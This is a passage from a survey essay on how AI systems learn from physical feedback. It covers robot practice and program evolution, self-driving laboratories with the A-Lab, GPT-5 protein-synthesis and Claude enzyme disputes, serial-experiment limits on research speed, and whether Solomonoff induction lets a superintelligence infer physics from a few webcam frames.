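The model had more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. This suggests that a system can learn most of what it needs to handle objects in simple ways by watching, and needs relatively little experience to connect its own movements with their effects. It also fits Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing.

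Sixty-two hours was enough for grasping and placing, with people providing the goals as pictures, but that figure can't be assumed to hold for robots in general. The system used a single camera and had no sense of touch, so the result is little evidence about tasks that depend on force, such as tightening a screw firmly without stripping it.

### Learning from their own trials

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence had robots practise much longer tasks. They started with a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, and pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A model that only imitates is at best about as good as its demonstrations, and its small errors can build up. The team therefore let robots attempt the tasks, with a person sometimes stepping in to correct a mistake, and retrained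 the model on all the attempts and corrections.

The difficulty is to work out which of the thousands of movements in an attempt helped. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. A second network learns to estimate the total reward still to come, written *V*, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action is then

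$$A=(\text{reward over the next } N \text{ steps})+V(\text{after})-V(\text{before})$$

Suppose the network estimates that a half-folded shirt needs 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. During training, each action has a positive or negative label, depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold. When the robot is in use, the model is given the positive label and produces the kind of action that went with it in training. Bad attempts are still useful training data because they show the model which actions go with the negative label.

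Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final model succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. The starting model often failed this test, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robots succeeded 97% of the time.

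In box assembly, completions per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. Two established reinforcement learning methods did little better than the baseline on T-shirts and shorts, even with the same practice data, so physical trials help only if the training method can use them.

People still reset the scene, made corrections and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In some cases they only reported a physical outcome, such as spilled coffee, but whether a shirt is well folded is partly a matter of taste, so some of the reward was human judgement of the finished result. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes this alternation of practice and retraining as a way to check improvements on the robot between updates, and warns that simulated experience cannot replace measurements of physical outcomes.

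A robot can also improve without any change to its model. In *RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the coding model Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised the control program around a robot model whose parameters stayed fixed. It reviewed recordings of failures and revised the program up to five times, keeping only revisions that raised the success rate on practice tasks. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, the average success rate rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in new scenes and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks.

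They also compared the results with those of the usual remedy, training the robot model further on data from the benchmark. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for the two benchmarks where they did this. VLABench gives partial credit for incomplete tasks.

| Test | General model alone | With the evolved program | Model trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
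| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2 | 72.5 | 32.1 |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new scenes | 0.0 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new tasks | 0.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

These gains don't always come from the program supporting the robot model better. On WidowX, the general model kept the gripper open at every step, so the evolved program bypassed the model and moved the arm itself. On a third benchmark, RoboCasa-365, which the robot model had already trained on, the program made no difference in new scenes.

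All of this happened in simulation. The RoboCerebra benchmark resets its scene every 150 steps, and the program that evolved there stored this period in its memory and looked it up about 13 times per attempt. The stored period is correct and useful in the simulator but doesn't apply to real kitchens, which don't reset. Wu and colleagues list tests on physical robots as future work.

Trial and error by rewriting code can also make performance worse. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent's first revision lowered success on a simulated pouring task from 40% to zero, and its second raised it to 100%. A bad revision does almost no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot it could cause a day of spills. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) nevertheless describes coding agents that explore and improve a robot's skills on real hardware from the start. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the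 two approaches in *RoboEvo²*. They developed a control program in simulation and moved it to a real Unitree robot, where it collected the demonstrations used to train the robot's model. This is a possible way around Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem, because the robot can gather data before it is good enough for a customer to want it.

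## Laboratory experiments proposed or run by AI systems

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results influence what the software tries next. The machines are older than the software. Nautilus traces them to 1957, when the clinical chemist Leonard Skeggs introduced a device that let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour. It moved the samples through a tube, separated by air bubbles, so it needed no robot hands.

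The work runs in a loop of five steps. To strengthen the new alloy, the system would propose a heat treatment, a machine would prepare a sample, an instrument would measure its strength, a program would interpret the reading, and the system would update its predictions before proposing another treatment. People set the goal, decide which treatments the system may try, load the metal, and write the rules for rejecting a faulty reading. They also do whatever machines can't, including steps that depend on skills they can't put into words. Nautilus gives an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use, of which only a few hundred have automated versions. Price is one reason, since an ordinary centrifuge costs about $2,000 and an automated one $80,000.

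### Choosing the next experiment

Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments using a surrogate model, a formula fitted to the results so far. For each untried experiment, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. An acquisition rule combines the two into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

One common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new result will beat the best one so far, counting anything worse as zero. If the surrogate's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this is

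$$\text{EI}=(\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the predicted result, *σ* the uncertainty and *b* the best result so far. *φ(z)* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ(z)* is the share of its area to the left of *z*. Suppose the strongest sample of the alloy has reached 300 megapascals (MPa), and the system is considering three temperatures:

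| Treatment | Predicted strength (MPa) | Uncertainty (MPa) | Chance of beating 300 | Expected improvement (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 °C | 305 | 5 | 84% | 5.4 |
| 560 °C | 290 | 30 | 37% | 7.6 |
| 350 °C | 250 | 20 | 0.6% | 0.04 |

The rule chooses 560 °C because, although that sample will probably be weaker than the record, a success there would beat the record by about 20 MPa on average. If the sample reaches only 270 MPa, the surrogate also lowers its predictions for 550 and 570 °C, because it assumes that similar treatments give similar results. The next experiment will then be at 500 °C.

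This rule would almost never choose 350 °C, which is sensible if the only aim is a strong alloy. But a strong sample at 350 °C would be the most informative result, because it would show that the surrogate was badly wrong. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such tests on purpose. Its language-model agents control equipment that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. They write down hypotheses about the process, then test both conditions they predict will succeed and conditions they predict will fail. In 18 experiments, they found an abrupt temperature threshold for crystallization and a narrow range, 650 to 690 °C, that gave the best films. Experiments inside that range alone would have produced good films without showing where the range ended. This was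 a single campaign on a material that people have made for decades, so it is better evidence that the method works than that it can find anything new.

### The A-Lab dispute

In 2023, the A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California used the lab to make inorganic compounds that computers had predicted to be stable and that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported. The predictions came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, and from Google DeepMind. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) explains that language models trained on published papers proposed the recipes. Robots then mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument recorded how each product scattered X-rays.

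Software compared the powder's scattering pattern with those expected from known and predicted structures to estimate how much of the powder was the target compound. According to *Materials Discovery in Combinatorial and High-throughput Synthesis and Processing* (2025), if the estimate was half or less, an algorithm looked for a recipe whose reactions would release more energy in forming the target. The team reported 41 new materials in 17 days.

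In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave argued that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Much of their criticism concerned disorder. When a predicted crystal contains two similar metals in strict alternation, the metals in the real powder may instead occupy the same positions at random, which would make it a different and perhaps long-known compound. Strict alternation adds extra peaks to the X-ray pattern, but these can be so weak that the two patterns look almost the same. The critics thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

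The A-Lab's X-ray measurements were real-world feedback, but the system received only an interpretation of them. The software that used them to identify the product also determined whether the A-Lab kept trying. If the software mistook a familiar compound for the target, the A-Lab recorded a success and moved on, and no later experiment would have exposed the mistake.

The A-Lab team published a correction in *Nature* in 2026. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the correction upholds 36 of the 40 successes claimed from 57 targets and calls the other four inconclusive. The team also concedes a great deal on novelty, now claiming only that the materials were new to the prediction platform, which is much weaker than claiming they were new to chemists. Because the correction is the team's own reanalysis, it may not persuade critics who doubted the identifications.

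Similar disputes have arisen over predictions made without laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a critique that found little evidence that the candidates in GNoME, Google DeepMind's large set of predicted crystals, were at once new, credible and useful. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites the argument that MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of crystal structures, predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

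### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

There was less risk of misidentifying the product in the largest experiment in which a language model chose the designs, because the target was a protein that glows green. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston, and had it look for cheaper recipes for making the protein by cell-free synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, using lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars and building blocks.

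In each of six rounds, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 recipes with four copies of each, plus controls. A program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. The machines mixed the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next plates. People wrote the machines' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

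The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe. Its yield (titer) was 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. The paper reports 29,527 recipes on 480 plates, though the numbers for the individual rounds add up to 28,008 recipes. Elsewhere it reports 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, which presumably includes runs outside the six rounds. OpenAI used that larger figure in its announcement.

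GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the 40% reduction in cost per gram. Multiplying cost per gram by yield gives about $1,680 per litre for the old recipe and $1,280 for the new one. Of the $400 saved, about $330 came from lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, with 25% lysate instead of the old recipe's 30% and about 40% less DNA. GPT-5's choices mainly affected the cheaper ingredients and the yield. The yield still matters a lot, because getting more protein from the same lysate lowers the cost of every gram.

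The yield is also hard to attribute. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA design. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the previous best recipe. Performance jumped, but the experiment doesn't show which changes were responsible. Having an ordinary acquisition rule choose from the same ingredients, with the same number of tests, would help show what the language model added. GPT-5 does deserve some credit for reasoning, because before it received the earlier paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients behind that paper's savings, such as ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA.

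Smith and colleagues also tried to pick out good designs in advance by having a language model, playing the role of a senior scientist, score GPT-5's designs in the first three rounds. The best recipes included both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring. Judging designs in advance did not clearly help here either, although the experiment wasn't set up to measure its value.

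The measurements led to improvements in the laboratory's methods as well as the recipes. GPT-5's first notebook entries reported that yields from identical wells varied by more than 40%. Staff then adjusted the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. In a later round, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error and designed a plate with little besides two sugars in each well, and the plate produced no protein. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors of this kind.

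The yield also depends heavily on the container. The $422-per-gram recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in small, hand-filled tubes but only 0.29 in the wells used for the search, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another recipe did equally well in tubes and reached 0.72 in the wells, at $430 per gram. When the team used one of its best recipes to make 12 other proteins, six appeared clearly in a standard test. This is roughly what one would expect, because the search had optimised the yield of one green protein.

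### Designs that other laboratories tested

An AI system can design experiments without running a laboratory, and some of the strongest results of 2026 came this way. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an effort to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Two Claude models chose where on each target to attach, ran existing protein-design programs, and screened the candidates by computer. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested them. Adaptyv Bio says it did not know which model had designed which protein.

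Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design bound. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a smooth and flexible bacterial protein, was confirmed to bind, although all had passed the computer screening. Anthropic chose the targets and the comparison, and most of the targets are standard and have published binders. But it couldn't influence whether a protein bound to its target, and the companies' tests could easily have shown that the designs failed. The campaign did not complete the feedback loop, because Claude didn't use these results to design a second set.

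According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, combines agents that search the literature with one that interprets laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments. People carry out the experiments. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, in which machines carry out the synthesis but the X-ray and electrical measurements are only semi-automated.

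Companies have announced much larger plans. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, launched in 2025 with $300 million to build laboratories where AI systems search for materials such as better superconductors. Michelle Lee told Nautilus that her company, Medra AI, would switch to humanoid robots in three years, then said that full human dexterity was more like five to ten years away. Such announcements are weak evidence of how well the loop works. The paper on GPT-5 and the report on binders at least include failures, and a competitor could try to reproduce the recipes.

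### The enzyme claim of September 2026

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the first discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists adapted CRISPR, a bacterial defence system with rows of repeated DNA, into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, unexplained reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed roughly 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

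One AI agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, and searched the literature. The enzyme was already known, but the agent found no earlier description of the arrangement, which Anthropic named ART. The preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA during infection, suggesting that these pieces somehow guide the enzyme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that people did all the laboratory experiments and that nobody yet knows what ART does.

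Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that research. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times's reporting, gives the fullest list of his claims. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA pieces more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that the company used them to train later models.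 Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

Mestre could have been first even if Claude never learned from his drafts. Unpublished work would not appear in the literature the agent searched, so Anthropic's first reply doesn't contradict his account of the dates.

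It is harder to judge whether Claude learned about ART from Mestre. The session records support Anthropic's account, because they show the agent examining the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a model could have this general ability and also faintly remember from training that this family of enzymes deserved attention. Such a memory might have helped ART stay on the list as it shrank from 3,500 candidates to 20, even if no record shows it. Researchers could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. They could also add an invented arrangement to the database, equally odd and certainly undescribed, and see whether the agents find it. Success would show that Claude can make this kind of discovery unaided, but not that it did so with ART.

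Even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, Claude relied on both human knowledge and physical data. Machines read the DNA sequences from organisms with little human interpretation. Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look at reverse transcriptases, and decades of published work on CRISPR had suggested that a row of repeats beside an enzyme might be important. If Claude had instead learned of ART from Mestre's drafts, a person would have noticed it first. The claim would then be evidence that Claude remembers human work well, but hardly any evidence that AI can find things in raw data that people have missed.

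### Why faster thinking has a limit

Claude's agents searched in 21 hours through data that would have taken an expert weeks or months, but finding out what ART does will take experiments. In a simple model of a research project, the total time is

$$T=\frac{H}{s}+nL$$

where *H* is the thinking time without AI, *s* is how many times faster AI makes the thinking, *n* is the number of experiments that have to run one after another, and *L* is the length of each. Suppose a project needs 700 days of thinking and ten experiments of 30 days, each of which depends on the result of the last. It takes 1,000 days without AI. Thinking ten times faster reduces this to 370 days, and thinking a hundred times faster to 307. No speed-up can bring it below 300, so even instant thinking makes the project only 3.3 times as fast.

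Running experiments in parallel can save time. The metallurgist who located a melting point by halving the range needed ten tests in a row to narrow 1,000 degrees to about one. With 31 furnaces, she could test 31 evenly spaced temperatures at once and divide the range by 32, so two rounds would match the precision of the ten tests. If each round takes 30 days, she finishes in 60 days instead of 300, but uses 62 samples instead of ten. To finish in one round, she would need 1,023. Self-driving laboratories are well suited to using more materials to save time. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* mentions one called Rainbow, which carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals. Running experiments in parallel helps less when nobody can specify the second experiment before seeing the first result, as when the first reveals an unexpected compound.

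Better choices reduce *n*. If papers on similar alloys suggest that the melting point is between 580 and 660 °C, seven successive tests will find it to within a degree. If the papers are wrong and the melting point is 570 °C, every sample will melt, and she will know to look elsewhere. Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where the simulator is reliable. The 90 failed binder designs had looked good on a computer, and a third of the brick robots that passed in simulation failed on the real course.

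The length of an experiment isn't always fixed. GPT-5's six rounds of experiments took six months, although their 20-hour incubations add up to only five days. Much of the remaining time was presumably spent preparing materials, waiting for machines and improving the procedure. The last three rounds took only two months. Interpretation can be slow too. Anthropic describes a chemical sample that would normally take two or three minutes to measure by nuclear magnetic resonance. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, whereas Claude Opus 5 processed the same raw data in 23 minutes. Many laboratories could therefore become much faster before chemistry or biology limited their speed.

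In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He accepts that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that some delays may be irreducible. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up is impossible if serial experiments take up more than a tenth of the original time, unless AI also reduces their number or length. Amodei expects it to do so, partly through better methods of measurement. He also argues that many major discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had seen CRISPR's repeats in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize that they could use the system to edit genes. Experiments alone don't explain that delay, although the neglected clue is easier to identify afterwards than to pick out from thousands of others at the time.

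In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the most valuable new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let these grow rapidly for the sake of AI. Running experiments in parallel does little to address this objection. Ginkgo's machines could test thousands of bad recipes and waste only some reagents, but nobody could ethically give patients thousands of untested drugs to see which ones worked.

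This argument is strongest for questions about slow effects in people, and weaker for the laboratory work that comes before. Adding patients does not shorten a trial that has to follow each of them for five years. Researchers could shorten later trials by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome. But to show that the sign is reliable, they would first need a full five-year trial, or an old one whose organisers had kept the blood samples.

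## How much can be inferred from very little data

An AI system that has to wait weeks for each experiment should learn as much as possible from every result. Yudkowsky thinks people fall far short of this. His essay *That Alien Message* (2008), which is mostly a science-fiction story, argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out a great deal of physics from observations from which a person would learn almost nothing.

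### The message in the stars

In the story, a population much cleverer than ours sees stars brighten or dim, one every second. The changes form a binary message. Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 32-bit cells per row. The message stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

After years of analysis, two main theories remain. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes from step to step by fixed rules. Students who see only the first 32 of the 256 rows and have to predict the rest come up with the same two theories but nothing better.

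A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, match small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Even in the story, brilliant people needed a little new data to settle a question they had thought about for years. The data settled it quickly because people had already worked out both theories.

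Yudkowsky then turns to the real world and imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, a vastly intelligent system that gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly as data arrive. If this system saw a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not the leading one.

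The weak version of this claim is that general relativity would be among the theories the system had thought of. The strong version is that the frames would give the system good reason to rank general relativity above most of its rivals.

Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can infer. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so singling out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses takes at least ten bits. A theory that takes 10,000 bits to state would need about 10,000 bits of data. A single uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so the frame has much less information than that, but the number of bits alone doesn't rule out the strong claim. The claim also requires that some of those bits depend on which theory of gravity is true.

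### Solomonoff's bound

The formal support for Yudkowsky's view comes from Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of universal prediction in the 1960s. His predictor considers every program a computer could run. A program of *ℓ* bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The predictor drops every program whose output contradicts the data and bases its next prediction on the combined weight of the remaining programs.

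*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects 4, but the street could follow the prime numbers, which would make the next house 5. Suppose the shortest program for ordinary counting takes 10 bits and the shortest for the rival pattern takes 15. Both fit the three houses, so a predictor that halves a program's weight for each extra bit gives odds of 32 to 1 for 4 over 5. If the next house is number 5, that rules out the counting program.

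Suppose a *K*-bit program generates an endless sequence. The predictor never drops this program, so it always gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. Its total surprisal, which language models are also scored on in pretraining, is therefore at most *K* bits, however long the sequence runs. Hutter (2011) adds in *Universal Learning Theory* that no predictor can do much better on most sources, because it has to make errors roughly in proportion to *K*.

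A similar bound holds when the source involves chance. If $\mu_t$ is the true probability that the next bit is 1, and $M_t$ is the predictor's, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The factor ln 2 converts bits to natural logarithms, and the half comes from a standard inequality between squared error and surprisal. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, also includes a constant that depends on the choice of computer.

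For *K* = 10,000, the total is about 3,466. Predicting 50% for a bit that is certain to be 1 gives a squared error of 0.25, so the predictor can make fewer than 14,000 predictions that poor, even in an endless sequence. That is about 0.3% of the bits in the message from the stars, so the predictor would learn the message very quickly if a 10,000-bit program could generate it.

### What the bound leaves out

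No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method could do the same job. For any prediction program, a second program can run it at every step and output whichever bit it rates as less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the prediction program never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance. So no machine that someone could build is guaranteed to meet the bound. Real programs may still do well at physics, because the movements of an apple aren't chosen to defeat a particular predictor.

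The value of *K* also depends on which computer the predictor uses, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This difference stops mattering over a long enough sequence, but three frames are too few. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also identifies a conflict between two defences of the theory. The first answers the objection about the choice of computer by pointing to the long run. The second answers the objection about computability by proposing approximations that a computer could run, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

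In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff treats the choice of computer as a way to build in prior knowledge. A researcher can include concepts she expects to be useful, which shortens the programs that use them and reduces the error. He adds that *K* jumps when a system suddenly switches from answering questions about algebra to answering questions about linguistics. An impressive inference from very little data may therefore depend on a lot of built-in knowledge.

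A case from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows how much the starting assumptions can matter. Two people have each seen 100 ravens, all black. One began by treating every possible percentage of black ravens as equally likely. The other gave a 50% chance to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and spread the rest evenly. The calculation gives:

| After 100 black ravens | Started with every percentage equally likely | Started with a 50% chance of "all black" |
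|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next raven is black | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Chance that the next 1,000 are all black | 9% | 99% |
| Chance that all ravens are black | 0% | 99% |

They almost agree about the next raven but disagree completely about the law. The person who started with an even spread will never believe the law, even after seeing a million black ravens, because an even spread gives any single exact percentage zero probability. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this by giving every computable hypothesis a nonzero probability.

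That also makes the weak claim about the apple true, but only trivially. Solomonoff's scheme assigns general relativity some probability before the first frame, and would still assign it some if the webcam never showed an apple.

The bound applies to prediction, not to discovering the true law. Hutter notes that if two hypotheses make the same predictions forever, the predictor may never settle on the right one, but it can still predict well. Under the bound, the errors can also come at any time, including all at the beginning, and nobody can determine in general when they will occur.

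The guarantee is weaker still if only part of the data follows a rule, such as the position of the apple in a video where everything else is unpredictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which some bits follow a computable rule. The total squared error on those bits is finite, but their general bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. The bound might be useful for a short rule, but it guarantees practically nothing for one of 10,000 bits. They get a much better bound for rules that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

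Finally, *K* includes more than the length of the laws of physics. The program has to generate the pixels, so it must also describe the apple, the light, the background and the camera.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed the strong claim in a 2023 essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that the first few images would be extremely informative. A system might infer from two views of a slightly rotated apple that it is looking at solid objects in three dimensions, and a third frame could show that the apple speeds up. But he argues that new frames quickly become less informative, and that frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the first 2,000.

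A rough calculation shows how little three frames contain about gravity. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. If the apple's height is $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ in successive frames, its acceleration gives

$$|y_3-2y_2+y_1| = g\,\Delta t^2 = \frac{9.8}{30^2}\ \text{m}\approx 11\ \text{mm}$$

or 11 pixels. If the system can locate the apple to within half a pixel, this figure could be off by as much as 2. The three frames therefore provide one rough number about the fall. They can't show whether the acceleration is constant, which would take a fourth frame, and the predictions of Newton and Einstein for this number differ by no more than about one part in a billion.

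titotal lists several explanations that fit such frames equally well. The table adds some of the evidence that would count against each.

| Explanation of the fall | Evidence against it that the frames don't contain |
|---|---|
| The camera is on an accelerating spaceship | Objects fall in different directions in different parts of the world |
| The ground pulls on everything with constant strength | The pull is weaker at high altitude |
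| Objects have an unseen property, like electric charge | All materials fall at the same rate |
| Masses attract each other, as in Newton's theory | Mercury's orbit |

Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation, because they accelerate downwards rather than towards each other. Explaining their fall by attraction between masses requires assuming that there is an unseen object below the picture, about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as an apple.

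The attraction between the apples themselves is real but far too weak for a webcam to detect. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. He gets the force about right, at roughly $2\times10^{-12}$ newtons, but gives the same number for the acceleration because he forgets to divide by the mass. It should be

$$a=\frac{Gm}{r^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-11}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

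In ten seconds, gravity would move each apple 1.3 nanometres towards the other, about 13 times as far as he calculates. In otherwise empty space, they would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days he gives. His conclusion still holds, because 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of around 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational force between the two. If the apples also changed the airflow so that it drew them together, nobody could distinguish this effect from gravity using the video, for the same reason that nobody could work out from a log how the lamp and the valve were wired.

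Henry Cavendish separated them in 1797 and 1798. He hung a horizontal rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed lead balls of about 160 kg beside the small ones. An enclosure kept out draughts. The Earth pulled equally on both ends of the rod, so the slight turn he measured came from the pull of the large balls, which was about one fifty-millionth of a small ball's weight. (titotal describes the result as a rotation of 50 millionths of a degree, apparently confusing this ratio with the angle.) As titotal points out, nobody performs an experiment like this by accident, and no analysis of falling apples could replace it.

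The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get from a webcam. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, the first estimate, from 1859.) If a webcam had a clear view of Mercury and each pixel covered 100 arcseconds of sky, the discrepancy would take more than two centuries to span one pixel, though averaging many frames could make it detectable sooner.

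### Simplicity, bridging rules and mathematics

When two theories predict the same pixels, seeing the frames doesn't change their relative odds, which depend only on how probable each theory was beforehand. Commenters on LessWrong, where titotal also published his essay, therefore focused on whether general relativity is less simple than Newton's theory. One objected that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default without justification. Newton's theory is much easier to compute with, but Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. For a system that knew the geometry of curved spaces as well as people know flat space, Einstein's equations might be about as short as Newton's.

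titotal doubted this, and replied that anyone simulating the scene would use neither theory. A constant downward acceleration is shorter than both and fits just as well. He did concede that general relativity may have been the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including how light and electromagnetism behave. The three frames don't contain those facts, whereas old physics texts do, so researchers who ask a language model trained on such texts to rediscover relativity are posing a different problem. On the frames alone, titotal's reply seems right.

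Other commenters discussed bridging rules, the part of a program that connects the laws of physics to the pixels. One suggested that these rules are much longer than the laws. If so, Solomonoff's predictor might give more weight to stranger laws that need simpler bridging rules, such as laws that describe patterns on a flat grid without any apples or cameras. Another estimated that the laws would take less than a kilobyte and the bridging rules perhaps a megabyte, and thought a gigabyte of video might be enough to find both.

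These guesses greatly weaken the guarantee for small amounts of data. If the message from the stars needed a one-megabyte program (8 million bits), Solomonoff's bound on total squared error would be about 2.8 million. Someone who predicted 50% for every bit of the message would have a total squared error of at most 1.05 million, so a predictor could satisfy the bound without learning anything from the message. A learner could still discover parts of the program early on, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

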